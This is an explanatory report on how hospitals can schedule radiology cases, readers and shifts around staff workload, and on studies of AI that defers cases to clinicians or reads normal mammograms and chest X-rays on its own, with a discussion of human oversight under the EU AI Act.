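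Software might help less experienced doctors decide from an X-ray whether it is safe to start feeding a patient. Thieme and colleagues cite an experiment by Drozdov and colleagues in which five clinicians made this decision for 335 X-rays. They were right 69% of the time on their own and 78% with AI. That is a worthwhile improvement, but even with AI they were wrong on about one X-ray in five. A hospital that relies on a human check needs someone on duty who can read these images well, and an experiment with five clinicians can't show how often hospitals have such a person overnight.

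Thieme and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in or around this process. They conclude that hospitals should build AI into checks that staff already make, such as following the feeding guidelines and reviewing the patient's information, rather than treat it as something separate that a human then has to verify. This could avoid adding a task for each tube, since a doctor has to look at the X-ray anyway. Hospitals would still need that doctor, and a more senior one to call when the doctor and the software disagree.

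## Scheduling cases and staff by workload

A hospital that can't hire more clinicians can still decide which cases they check, who checks each one and when people work. *Workload-aware scheduling* means making these decisions by how loaded the staff are, as well as by urgency. It works at three levels:

| Decision | Inputs | Rule | Output | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cases get human time | Chance and cost of an error by the AI and by a person; minutes per case; minutes available | Spend each minute where it prevents the most harm | A list of cases for people to read | The AI is confident but wrong, so nobody looks |
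| Who reads each case | Predicted reading times; specialties; each reader's current load | Even out the work without ignoring expertise or urgency | A worklist for each reader | Cases take much longer than predicted |
| When people work | Arrivals by hour; limits on shifts and volume; rest | Put readers where the demand is | A rota | More work arrives than the rota allows for |

### Which cases get human time

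*Deferral* is a rule by which an AI system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. In the standard version, the system defers whenever the person is more likely to be right than the AI. This works if people have unlimited time, but it doesn't account for how long the person would need or how many other cases are waiting.

With limited staff, the aim becomes:

**minimise total expected harm, subject to total human minutes ≤ minutes available**

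To solve this, a department works out what a human minute would achieve on each case:

**harm avoided per minute = (expected harm if the AI decides − expected harm if a person decides) / minutes the person needs**

It then gives people the cases with the highest values until the time runs out. The threshold is the value at which it stops. When more cases arrive or fewer readers are on duty, the time runs out sooner and the threshold rises.

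Here are five invented cases. Expected harm is the chance of an error multiplied by how serious it would be, in arbitrary points.

| Case | Expected harm, AI decides | Expected harm, person decides | Minutes needed | Harm avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Head CT, possible bleeding | 10% × 100 = 10 | 2% × 100 = 2 | 8 | 1.0 |
| B. Chest X-ray, faint spot | 20% × 30 = 6 | 10% × 30 = 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
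| C. CT scan to follow up a cancer | 30% × 40 = 12 | 10% × 40 = 4 | 20 | 0.4 |
| D. Wrist X-ray after a fall | 5% × 10 = 0.5 | 3% × 10 = 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| E. Chest X-ray that looks normal | 1% × 30 = 0.3 | 2% × 30 = 0.6 | 1 | −0.3 |

If the AI decides everything, the total expected harm is 28.8 points. With 40 human minutes available, a radiologist reads A, B, C and D in 31 minutes, and the total falls to 9.6. Case E stays with the AI even though 9 minutes remain, because in this example the radiologist is slightly more likely than the AI to get it wrong.

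With only 10 minutes available, the radiologist reads B and A, for a total of 17.8 points. The threshold is now between 0.4 and 1.0 points per minute, so C no longer qualifies. A department that ranked cases by expected harm alone would have started with C, which has the highest, and run out of time halfway through.

The threshold is only approximate when there are few cases. With 11 minutes, C has a higher value per minute than D but doesn't fit in the extra minute, so D is the best use of it. On a worklist of hundreds of scans, this makes little difference.

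Errors in the inputs matter much more. Suppose the AI's real chance of being wrong about case E is 5% rather than 1%. A human read would then avoid 0.9 points of harm per minute, which moves E from last place to third, ahead of C. But nobody would discover the error, because the rule never sends E to a person. A hospital that uses such a rule should therefore have people read a random sample of the cases the rule leaves out.

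Most hospitals have a clinician read every scan, so for now they could use the calculation to decide which scans get a second reader or a longer look. They could also use it to rank intensive care alerts when a doctor can't answer them all, though the harm from leaving each one unanswered would be hard to estimate.

### Limits that change during the day

The effect of a workload limit depends on the period over which a hospital counts its available minutes. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a maximum number of cases for each person in each batch, such as a working day, and points out that balancing work over a month is not the same as balancing it daily. A radiologist with 60 scans on Monday and none on Tuesday has a reasonable average workload but is overloaded on Monday. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity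 Constraints* (2026) uses long-run limits in a method that learns who is good at which tasks as the work goes on. Long-run limits might suit a contract with an outside reading company, but they would not prevent anyone from being overloaded on a given day.

A daily limit can still be too coarse, because ten spare minutes matter more when the worklist is long. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which is about checking the output of language models, makes the penalty for deferring a case depend on how busy the human experts are at that moment. In a reading room, a scan that takes six minutes to read and goes ahead of ten others adds an hour of waiting in total. If the worklist is empty, the same scan delays nobody unless another arrives within six minutes.

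### Readers who get tired

A human read may also prevent less harm late in a shift. If tiredness raised the radiologist's chance of an error on case A from 2% to 6%, a human read would avoid 4 points of harm (0.5 per minute) instead of 8. A rule that accounted for fatigue would then leave more cases to the AI as the shift went on, or pass them to a fresher colleague.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a rule of this kind. Their program, FALCON, assigns each image to the person or the AI based on the image itself and how many the person has already handled. It learns by trial and error on thousands of simulated sessions. During training, a penalty grows whenever the person's share of the work falls outside a set range. The lower limit helps oversight because it stops the program from gradually assigning nearly everything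 to the AI.

The people in these sessions were simulated too. Their accuracy rose briefly as they warmed up, then dropped as they tired. In the test on images of colon tissue, it peaked at 90% to 100%, then fell towards 60% to 70%. FALCON did better than four older deferral methods on all four sets of images, but its advantage depended heavily on how fast people tired. On a set of everyday photographs, when people stayed accurate, FALCON averaged 79.6% accuracy across different ways of splitting the work, compared with 78.8% for the best older method. When people tired rapidly, the averages were 72.4% and 67.4%.

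The assumption that readers tire quickly looks doubtful for breast screening. Zhang and colleagues also tested FALCON using the decline reported in a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. But the much larger English trial found no significant fall in cancer detection as readers went longer without a break. If readers in practice are more like those in the English trial, a fatigue-aware rule would bring little benefit and would take cases away from people who could still read them well.

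Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, used chest X-rays and a more realistic pattern of changes in performance. They based it on a study of trainee radiologists whose performance declined over each working day, partly recovered after midday breaks and recovered less towards the end of the week. They exaggerated this pattern to make differences between methods easier to see. The combined team of AI and simulated radiologist had a 79% chance of ranking an X-ray with a given finding above one without it when the method ignored the time, and an 84% chance when the method adapted to it. With an emergency department's pattern, the chance rose from 77% to 81%.

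The researchers compared an adaptive method that learned a separate rule for each time slot in the day with one that also tracked whether the radiologist's recent answers had been right. The two did equally well, which suggests that hospitals could get most of the benefit from a timetable, without keeping a running score for each radiologist. Tracking recent answers helped more when a person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but even then it added at most about 0.6 percentage points in a test with photographs.

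Neither simulation accounts for some cases being harder for the person than others, though such differences are a large part of why a hospital would want a human to look. Zhang and colleagues also treat every case as equally tiring, so a wrist X-ray adds as much fatigue as a whole-body scan. Mou and colleagues did replay real answers from three people who had labelled photographs, and found gains of 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. No clinician has yet worked with either system.

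### Splitting radiologists between two queues

Triage makes patients wait longer if their scans show disease but the AI does not flag them. Cai and Zychlinski (2025), in *When AI Is Not Enough*, used queueing theory to work out how a group of radiologists should divide their time between a queue of flagged scans and a queue of unflagged ones. Their model gives each queue a priority score:

**priority = (cost of waiting × reading speed / rate at which patients give up waiting) + (value of correcting an AI error × share of errors in the queue × speed of correcting them)**

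Radiologists go first to the queue with the higher score, and any who aren't needed there take the other queue. The first part of the formula is a standard rule for queues in which some people give up waiting. Cai and Zychlinski added the second part to account for the AI's mistakes.

In one of their examples, 15% of patients have the disease and the AI's specificity is 90%. Finding a missed disease is worth 15 times as much as correcting a false alarm. Putting those inputs into the formula gives these scores:

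| AI sensitivity | Share of unflagged scans that show disease | Priority of flagged scans | Priority of unflagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.9% | 32.4 | 23.5 |
| 50% | 8.9% | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| 20% | 13.6% | 31.9 | 32.6 |

The usual order, with flagged scans read first, is right unless the AI's sensitivity is below about 26%. At 90% sensitivity, the order would change only if finding a missed disease were worth about seven times more than in the example. The model therefore supports ordinary triage for reasonably good software, as long as someone eventually reads the unflagged scans.

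The model also allows for the extra time that radiologists may need when the AI is wrong, which Cai and Zychlinski call the anchoring effect. If a wrong AI result makes a case take 2.2 times as long as a similar case with a correct result, a hospital may be better off without the software.

The model assumes that radiologists correct every AI error they see, which limits what it can show about oversight. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced readers accepted wrong suggestions more than half the time. If radiologists miss errors equally often in both queues, the value of a correction shrinks, and at 90% sensitivity the scores for flagged and unflagged scans move closer together. Flagged scans would still come first, because even with no corrections they would score 26.6 and unflagged scans 22.1.

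The model's total benefit is also a poor guide to which software to buy. It counts each corrected error as a gain, so in this example the benefit falls as the AI gets more sensitive, because the AI misses fewer diseases. All the results come from calculations and computer experiments that used no hospital data.

### Sharing cases among readers

Once a department knows which cases need a person, it has to decide who reads them. Giving everyone the same number of cases is simple but can be very unfair. Ten head scans at 10 minutes each take less than two hours, while ten complicated body scans at 30 minutes each take five. Dividing cases by expected reading time is fairer, provided the estimates are good and each scan goes to someone who knows how to read it.

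Ambrosi, Bortolotto and colleagues (2026) tried scheduling by workload in *A Predictive-Prescriptive Analytics Framework for Fair Computed Tomography Scheduling*, using records from a busy trauma centre in Pavia, Italy. Two radiologists cover each daytime shift there, one for the brain and spine and one for the rest of the body. Emergency scans arrive unpredictably, but about 15 follow-up scans a week can be moved to another day. Moving one changes how much reporting a particular radiologist has on a particular morning.

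The method first uses software trained on past scans to predict how long each new scan and its report will take, based on the type of scan, the patient and the radiologist. A second program then assigns each patient a day, a scanner and a radiologist, with the aim of keeping patients close to their preferred dates and spreading the reporting evenly.

To spread the work, the program first minimises the heaviest workload any radiologist has on a single day. It holds that maximum fixed, then minimises the next heaviest, and so on. Minimising the total workload would not achieve this, because a schedule with a low total can still overload one radiologist on one day. The program also reserves set amounts of time for emergency and inpatient work, and it assigns scans only to radiologists in the right specialty.

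Ambrosi and colleagues had data on 26,945 CT examinations from June 2021 to December 2022, and kept the last 20 weeks for testing schedules. They compared a strict schedule, with 12 of the 15 patients on their preferred day and three a day away from it, with more flexible ones:

| | Strict schedule | Best result with more flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on the busiest radiologist-day | 576.6 min | 494.7 min |
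| Reporting on the least busy radiologist-day | 231.0 min | 299.8 min |

Allowing patients' scans to move by one or two days produced most of the gain. A shift that short matters little for follow-up scans, 99% of which had low or no urgency.

However, a balanced schedule can still contain too much work. The busiest radiologist has about two and a quarter hours of reporting left at the end of the six-hour morning shift. The program allows this because radiologists in Pavia can finish follow-up reports later. It can't remove the emergency work that fills most of the day, and it can't reassign the scans because each shift has only one radiologist per specialty.

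The 82-minute improvement also compares two schedules the program produced with different settings, not the program's schedule with what the hospital was doing before. The patients' preferred days were random, so real preferences might leave less room. When the team assumed that 60% of patients wanted the first day of the week, even the strictest workable schedule had to move seven of the 15, three of them by two days. Nobody has used these schedules with real patients yet.

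The predictions of reporting time are the weakest part. Reports took 30 minutes on average, but the times varied greatly. Predicting the average for every report gave a typical error of 19 minutes, and the most accurate software reduced this only to 16. The software's predictions still improved the schedules. Schedules based on simple averages scored 22% worse than schedules made with every duration known in advance, while those based on the chosen software scored 15% worse. The chosen software was not quite the most accurate at predicting reporting times, so a hospital should judge a prediction tool by the quality of the resulting schedules.

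If schedules use predicted reading times for individual radiologists, faster readers get more cases for the same pay. When one radiologist reports a scan in 10 minutes and a colleague takes 15, 300 minutes of work means 30 scans for the first and 20 for the second. The faster reader is also more exposed to any errors that come from high volume. A department could avoid this by using the average time for each type of scan, but its schedules would be less accurate. Staff would probably have views on which method is fairer.

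### An AI-ordered worklist in Singapore

Radiologists at Changi General Hospital in Singapore have tested a shared worklist ordered by AI. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays twice. They first read them in order of arrival, as usual. After a break of at least four weeks, they read the same X-rays with AI, which sorted them into critical, urgent, non-urgent and normal, and listed its findings for the radiologist to accept or reject. A tool then turned the accepted findings into a report.

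| Median | Reporting time per X-ray, without AI | Reporting time, with AI | Start of session to finished report, without AI | Start of session to finished report, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All X-rays | 2 min | 32 s | 676 min | 56 min |
| Critical (28 X-rays) | 3 min | 1 min 56 s | 563 min | 19 min |
| Normal (415 X-rays) | 2 min | 12 s | 672 min | 64 min |

Without AI, critical X-rays waited about as long as the rest. When AI reordered the X-rays, radiologists typically finished the critical ones 45 minutes before the normal ones.

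The large fall in the overall wait is much harder to interpret. If the radiologists had shared the X-rays equally and read without stopping, at two minutes each, the average report would have been ready after a little over two hours. The actual average was 14.6 hours, and slow reading can't explain most of that. The first readings were part of routine work, so the measured time probably included other duties and perhaps nights at home. Sridharan and colleagues warn that their measure depends on the length of the session and is not how long a patient waited.

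The time per report is more informative, but the study's design makes the saving look larger than it would be in daily use. The radiologists had already seen every X-ray once. They also had to use the reporting tool, and a different computer system timed each set of readings. The new worklist and the reporting tool were introduced together, so the study can't separate their effects, though reordering the worklist alone shouldn't make an individual report faster.

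At twelve seconds for a normal X-ray, the radiologists may not have looked carefully. They removed at least one AI finding in 47% of cases and added one in 3%, which is some evidence that they were paying attention. But the study did not check whether their reports were right. It also provides almost no evidence about critical care, because only five of the X-rays came from intensive care.

This worklist ranks cases by urgency, regardless of who is reading or how busy they are. Changi is also a large, fully staffed hospital. Sridharan and colleagues point out that a department with fewer radiologists might keep putting off normal and non-urgent X-rays, so those patients would wait longer than before.

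### Shifts, night cover and limits on volume

The rota determines how many minutes of staff time are available to the other two levels. Changing it can help even if total hours stay the same.

A hypothetical department has 34 hours of reading to do each day and 42 hours of radiologist time. Three radiologists work in the morning, two in the afternoon and evening, and one at night, but most scans arrive after lunch. The table compares this rota with one that moves one radiologist from the morning to the afternoon and evening shift.

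| Shift | New work arriving | Current rota | Changed rota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00–14:00 | 10 hours | 3 readers, 18 hours available | 2 readers, 12 hours available |
| 14:00–20:00 | 16 hours | 2 readers, 12 hours available | 3 readers, 18 hours available |
| 20:00–08:00 | 8 hours | 1 reader, 12 hours available | 1 reader, 12 hours available |

Under the current rota, the later shift leaves four hours of work unfinished, so the night radiologist has 12 hours of reading to do in a 12-hour shift and no time for a break. Under the changed rota, utilisation is 83% on the morning shift, 89% on the later shift and 67% on the night shift, so no shift leaves a large backlog for the next. Nobody works longer hours, but someone has to agree to work evenings.

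Rescheduling staff is harder at night because often only one person is available. Error rates differed little between day and night in the radiology studies described earlier, so the main danger may be a lone reader with a long queue rather than the hour itself. Still, a hospital shouldn't rely on night staff to report when they are too tired. Ren, Qu and Sun (2026) note in *Human-centered digital ecosystem* that healthcare workers may feel they have adapted to several nights in a row while alertness tests still show impairment.

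A hospital could also vary how people and AI share the work by time of day. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* suggests that a trauma centre might have AI read chest X-rays first overnight, and have doctors read them first when teaching trainees. Nobody has tested this proposal, and the overnight arrangement could make wrong AI results more persuasive when the reader is alone.

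The trainees on whom Mou and colleagues based their simulation partly recovered from tiredness after a midday break, but the English screening trial gives no reason to force breaks on screening readers. A sensible rota would let everyone take a break, with someone to cover the worklist, but would not make screening readers stop at fixed intervals.

Limits on volume are hard to keep without enough staff. Suppose 120 CT and MRI scans arrive each day. The neuroradiology researchers recommended a limit per shift, with an upper figure of 26 scans and a lower figure of 19. The department needs five radiologist shifts a day at the upper figure and seven at the lower. If it has only four and enforces the limit of 26, then 16 scans go unread every day, or 80 by the end of a five-day week.

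A limit on the number of scans also makes short, easy ones more attractive, because each counts the same as a difficult one. A limit on expected minutes would be fairer, but the minutes are hard to predict, which is also the weakness of the Pavia schedules.

Ren and colleagues argue that hospitals should set up formal fatigue risk management before turning to AI. This generally means identifying the shifts on which tiredness is most likely to cause harm, changing them, and checking whether the change worked. They recommend that hospitals first fix staffing and schedules, then remove unnecessary tasks, and only then consider AI for the remaining burden.

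Ren and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which organisational changes, such as limits on working hours, reduced burnout among doctors more than resilience training did. That supports changing the rota instead of telling staff to cope better, but it doesn't show that the changes made anyone more accurate. Ren and colleagues also rely mainly on observational research, and hospitals with bad rotas may have other problems too. Their argument for fixing staffing first seems right in principle, but a hospital that has advertised a post for two years without success can't wait for full staffing before trying anything else.

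### Measuring workload without watching people

All three levels need an estimate of how much work there is. A department can make one by adding up the typical reading times for the scans on its worklist. If 20 scans are waiting at 30 minutes each and two radiologists are on duty, each has five hours of work. Even this simple estimate would be more useful than the number of scans alone for deciding when to call for help.

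Predicting a whole day more precisely is difficult. In Pavia, 16 reports would take eight hours on average, but a forecast for 16 particular reports would typically be wrong by about two hours, based on the errors Ambrosi and colleagues found and assuming the errors are independent. The computer records also don't show how long a radiologist spent on a report, so the team had to estimate it from when the scan ended and when the report was final, after allowing for other work in between.

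Measuring how *well* someone is working is harder still. A deferral system that tracks a radiologist's accuracy needs the right answers, which in medicine may take weeks to emerge or never appear. Mou and colleagues point out that such a system also gets answers only on the cases it sends to the radiologist. If it classifies the radiologist as tired and stops sending cases, it can't detect when the radiologist has recovered, so they suggest sending an occasional case to check.

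Radiologists may well object to a system that records their mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individuals. They want hospitals to use the records only to decide where cases go, and they want experts to be able to overrule the system. Ren and colleagues object particularly to software that infers stress or mood from a worker's face, voice or behaviour, because staff may feel they have to act cheerful while it monitors them. Neither group asked clinicians what they would accept.

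Monitoring could also change the behaviour it measures. If the system gives fewer cases to people who seem slow or tired, radiologists who take longer over each scan get lighter lists than colleagues who rush. For this reason, and to protect privacy, it makes sense to start with information about the work and the shift. In the chest X-ray simulation, a timetable did as well as individual tracking, and it doesn't require a record of anybody's errors.

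### When there is too much work for everyone

When radiologists have 42 hours for 50 hours of reading, a schedule can only determine which patients wait. A rule that works well on an ordinary day can serve some patients poorly when overload continues. In the five-case example, case C needs 20 minutes and comes third. If new cases like A and B keep arriving, nobody will ever read C, even though the AI has a 30% chance of getting it wrong.

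A hospital can limit long waits by raising a case's priority the longer it waits or by setting a maximum wait. Cai and Zychlinski extended their model to keep average waits below set limits for patients with and without the disease. But if cases keep arriving faster than staff can read them, the hospital will eventually miss some of its limits, whatever order it reads them in.

Their basic example shows how easily a model can hide overload. At 90% sensitivity, the four radiologists have enough work for about 4.3. The flagged scans get all the time they need, but about 11% of the patients whose scans are not flagged leave before anyone reads them. These departures keep the queue stable in the model. In a real hospital, the scan stays on the worklist even if the patient leaves, and somebody is still responsible for it.

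Radiologists in Pavia have to report emergency and inpatient scans within the same shift, working overtime if necessary, while follow-up reports can wait. Hospitals elsewhere also send scans to outside companies. This works only while those companies have readers to spare, which is less likely if every hospital in the region is short of staff on the same night.

Intensive care has fewer ways to relieve a heavy workload than radiology, because staff can't leave warnings for a less busy day. A unit could raise its alert threshold or call in staff from home, but none of the scheduling systems described here was tested in intensive care.

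Agreeing in advance what to do at each level of overload would help both radiology and critical care departments, because tired staff wouldn't have to work out the order of steps during a night shift. A radiology department might first postpone routine scans, then call in another reader, then stop optional second reads. If work still exceeds the time available, it can let the backlog grow, ask people to read faster than they safely can, or let AI complete some cases without a human reader.

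## Letting AI complete cases without a human reader

In *autonomous reading*, an AI system issues the final result for a case without a clinician looking at it. This removes some cases from the worklist, whereas better schedules only share out the available human time. But if the AI gets one of those cases wrong, nobody may notice until the patient comes back with symptoms.

### How a rule for unread cases works

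The software gives each case a score, and the hospital sets a threshold below which a normal result goes out without a human read. Moving the threshold changes both how much work disappears and how many sick patients get a normal result. Suppose 10,000 people have a scan and 100 of them have the disease:

| Threshold | Scans left unread | Patients with the disease among them |
|---|---|---|
| Looser (90% sensitivity, 90% specificity) | 8,920 | 10 |
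| Stricter (98% sensitivity, 50% specificity) | 4,952 | 2 |

Human readers would have missed some of these patients too, so the harm from not reading is

**extra missed patients = unread cases × share with the disease × share of those a human would have found**

Auditing a random sample of the unread cases works badly when misses are very rare. In PRAIM, the German screening study, radiologists found cancer in about one in 5,800 of the mammograms that the software had tagged as normal. At that rate, an audit of 1,000 mammograms has an 84% chance of finding no cancers. If the software missed five times as many cancers, the audit would still find none 42% of the time. An audit of 20,000 mammograms would show the difference clearly, with about 3 cancers expected at the original rate and 17 at the higher one, but it would add a lot of reading.

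### If nobody had read PRAIM's normal mammograms

Although two radiologists read every mammogram in PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 56.7% that the software tagged as normal. They counted all of these as normal results and removed any recall or cancer diagnosis that had come from them. The table gives adjusted rates per 1,000 women:

| | Control group | AI group, everything read | AI group, tagged mammograms unread |
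|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Recalls | 38.3 | 37.4 | 32.6 |
| Consensus meetings | 111.1 | 112.7 | 89.5 |

In this scenario, the AI group still had 16.7% more detected cancers than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.9% to 29.9%) and 15.0% fewer recalls (11.2% to 18.6%).

The extra cancers found came largely from the safety-net alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. A programme could keep those alerts and still have radiologists read every mammogram, so the extra cancers are not a reason to leave mammograms unread. Leaving the tagged mammograms unread would have meant missing 20 cancers in the AI group.

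A better argument for autonomous reading is that radiologists found few cancers by reading tagged mammograms. Across both groups, they recalled 3,067 women whose mammograms had the tag and found 45 cancers, or one for every 68 recalls, compared with one for every 6 recalls for the other mammograms. If each read took the average time that Eisemann and colleagues measured, radiologists spent about 126 hours reading tagged mammograms for each cancer they found, compared with less than 3 hours for the others.

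The calculation can't settle whether this would be safe, because it counts only the 45 cancers that radiologists found, and radiologists in the AI group could see the tag. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged mammograms in that group, compared with 2.3 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance or to radiologists choosing which mammograms to open in the AI viewer, but they may also have looked less carefully once they saw the tag. At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 61 cancers instead of 45, still only about 2% of all cancers detected.

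The scenario also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as they did in the study, but they might read differently when the list has no easy cases. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have interval cancer data, which require two to three years of follow-up. Those data could show how many women with a normal tag had a cancer that the software and both radiologists missed.

### Letting AI decide only when it is certain

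A Dutch team tested a rule under which the AI's decision stood if the AI was certain that a mammogram was normal or that the woman needed more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) describes the test, which used over 41,000 mammograms from more than 15,000 women screened between 2003 and 2018.

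The researchers tried several measures of uncertainty. The one that came closest to the radiologists' results was the *entropy* of the AI's average estimate *p* of the probability of cancer. For a choice between two outcomes, the standard formula is

**entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)**

Entropy is highest, at 1, when p is 50% and falls to about 0.08 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same cut-off can identify both clearly normal and clearly suspicious mammograms.

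The AI's predictions were certain for 38% of the mammograms, which reduced the radiologists' workload to 61.9% of its normal level. Per 1,000 examinations, the combined system found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women, while two radiologists found 6.7 and recalled 23.9. The AI was more accurate when its predictions were certain, but its sensitivity was still 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for radiologists. No radiologist reads the mammograms with certain predictions, so none can correct the AI's errors on them.

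Younger women with denser breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so the radiologists' list would contain more of them. According to Applied Radiology, the AI alone would have made the recall decision for nearly 20% of women. This presumably means women who were recalled, since only about 2.4% of examinations led to a recall. Having a radiologist confirm these recalls seems well worth the effort, because it would add a read for only about one in 200 examinations.

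These results come from old mammograms, so no patient was actually cleared by the AI alone. Sarah Verboom, one of the researchers, said a prospective trial was needed and that the main point was the value of measuring uncertainty, not that this was the best way to divide the work.

### A trial in Córdoba and a certificate in Berlin

A Spanish team has since tested AI-only reading of low-risk mammograms in a prospective trial of 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports on the study, which *Nature Medicine* published in March 2026. In the AI strategy, mammograms that the software rated low risk counted as normal without a human read, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The researchers compared this with ordinary double reading of the same mammograms, so radiologists still read every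 woman's mammogram.

The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. Among these women, that was about 31 more cancers detected and 219 more recalls. The added recalls can't have come from the unread mammograms, so they must result from how radiologists read the others with AI support.

Those recalls use up some of the time saved. The Norwegian researchers assumed one minute per read and one hour per recall, so the strategy would save about 660 hours of reading and add about 220 hours of further assessment. Detection and recalls both increased with ordinary mammography but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of images through the breast. The workload with tomosynthesis fell by 65.5%.

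In September 2026, Vara, a Berlin company whose software had been tested in PRAIM, received a CE mark, which a medical device needs before it can be sold in the EU. According to Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, the mark lets the software report clearly normal mammograms without a human reader in organised screening programmes. It does not cover women with symptoms, and at least one radiologist must read each remaining mammogram.

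The certificate does not mean that a trial has shown this way of working to be safe. Constantin points out that PRAIM tested a different arrangement, with two radiologists on every case. Vara funded the study, according to MedTech Dive.

The company attributes the certificate to its monitoring system, ATMON. Vara says ATMON tracks each screening site's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate, and returns the site to full human reading if these move outside set limits. Monitoring several signals at once makes sense because a small audit can reveal little. But a sudden return to full reading requires enough available radiologists. If a site had left 56.7% of its mammograms unread, as in the PRAIM scenario, its reading time would rise by about three-quarters. A programme that had given up those radiologist hours would have a growing backlog or a strong reason to ignore the warning.

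Vara does not expect programmes to adopt the software immediately. National guidelines still determine who must read a mammogram, and Germany's programme requires two radiologists.

### Normal chest X-rays

Autonomous software for chest X-rays came earlier. One such program, ChestLink, has the same class of CE mark, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. Sectra, which sells the program, says on its product page *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* that it reports and signs off normal X-rays without a radiologist.

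How much work this removes depends on how many of a hospital's X-rays are normal:

**share left unread ≈ share of X-rays that are normal × specificity**

In a study at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region, ChestLink cleared 120 of the 429 X-rays that radiologists had classified as normal, or 28%. But only about 28% of all the X-rays were normal, so AuntMinnie reports that the software could have taken over 7.8% of the total. RSNA reported a later Danish estimate of over 20% of the total, with fewer clinically relevant errors than in current practice. Plesner, who led that research, still wanted a test in live use before widespread adoption.

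The largest recent test ran for a year in five UK hospitals. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) had software analyse 63,083 chest X-rays without showing anyone its results. The software classified 12,422 (20%) as normal. Roughly 750 of these appeared to conflict with the radiologist's report, but in 412 cases the program used to sort reports into normal and abnormal had made a mistake. Experts reviewed the rest and found 31 clinically significant misses by the software.

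Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05% of all the X-rays. Among those the AI called normal, which a hospital might leave unread, it was 0.25%, or one in 400. A hospital with 100,000 chest X-rays a year would have about 49 significant misses, nearly one a week. Some hospitals might accept this if leaving normal X-rays to the AI got other patients their results much sooner. The study can't show how the rate compares with human performance, because it used radiologists' reports to find the AI's mistakes. If both the AI and the radiologist missed a tumour, it would not appear among the 31 misses.

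Storey and colleagues suggest only that these X-rays could go to the back of the queue. This is much safer than leaving them unread, because a radiologist would still find the 31 problems, though later.

Live use has also been harder than some hospitals hoped. Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands first evaluated AI that wrote complete chest X-ray reports. Oxipit, which developed ChestLink, says this "proved premature" because the software could not properly account for each patient's circumstances. The hospital then moved to sorting X-rays into normal and abnormal. Oxipit is describing its own customer, but as a vendor it has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty of automation.

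### A shorter list of harder cases

Because normal mammograms are quicker to read, leaving 57% of all mammograms unread would save only about 43% of the reading time at PRAIM's average speeds. The radiologists' list would also change:

| PRAIM | All mammograms | Only those without a normal tag |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per read | 51 s | 67 s |
| Time to read 100 mammograms | 85 min | 112 min |
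| Mammograms per cancer found | 160 | 70 |

A programme that kept its old target of mammograms per session would therefore require nearly a third more work. Any safety limit based on the number of scans would likewise allow more work than intended if researchers calculated it for a normal mix of easy and hard cases.

In Norway, cutting screen-reading time by 43% would free about 2.8 of the 6.5 staff-years spent on it, compared with 3.3 from replacing one reader on every mammogram. If consensus meetings and recalls also fell as much as in the PRAIM scenario, that would free about 1.5 more, for a total of about 4.3 of Norway's 70.7 full-time positions.

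The work left for radiologists may be more tiring. In *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) each imagined a radiologist's job in 2035. In the version by Beger, who works for the equipment maker GE HealthCare, AI handles the routine scans and radiologists get the ambiguous, rare and high-stakes ones. Radiologists would then lose some of the relief that easy cases now give them between difficult ones. But a reader who finds one cancer in every 70 mammograms may stay more alert than a reader who finds one in every 160. None of these studies measured radiologists' accuracy on a list with the easy cases removed.

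Trainees could also lose practice. Radiologists learn what normal variation looks like by reading many normal scans, and Beger and colleagues worry that some trainees may never develop that judgement. A department could let trainees read part of the audit sample, so that they learn from normal scans while checking the AI.

### What the law asks of the human

The EU's AI Act treats medical imaging AI of this kind as high-risk and requires human oversight. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, overrule outputs and stop the systems. The oversight must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy. Article 26 requires hospitals and other organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to Constantin,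 the oversight duty applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028.

People disagree about whether this means a clinician must look at every case. Vara reads the Act as requiring a human "on the loop", which monitoring each site can satisfy. But when Beger and colleagues published their job descriptions online, several commenters said the Act makes a radiologist's sign-off mandatory. Hovda and colleagues understood the Act and European screening guidelines to let AI replace at most one of the two readers. But they added that "overseen" still needs to be defined, and that a definition might allow AI to read low-risk mammograms alone.

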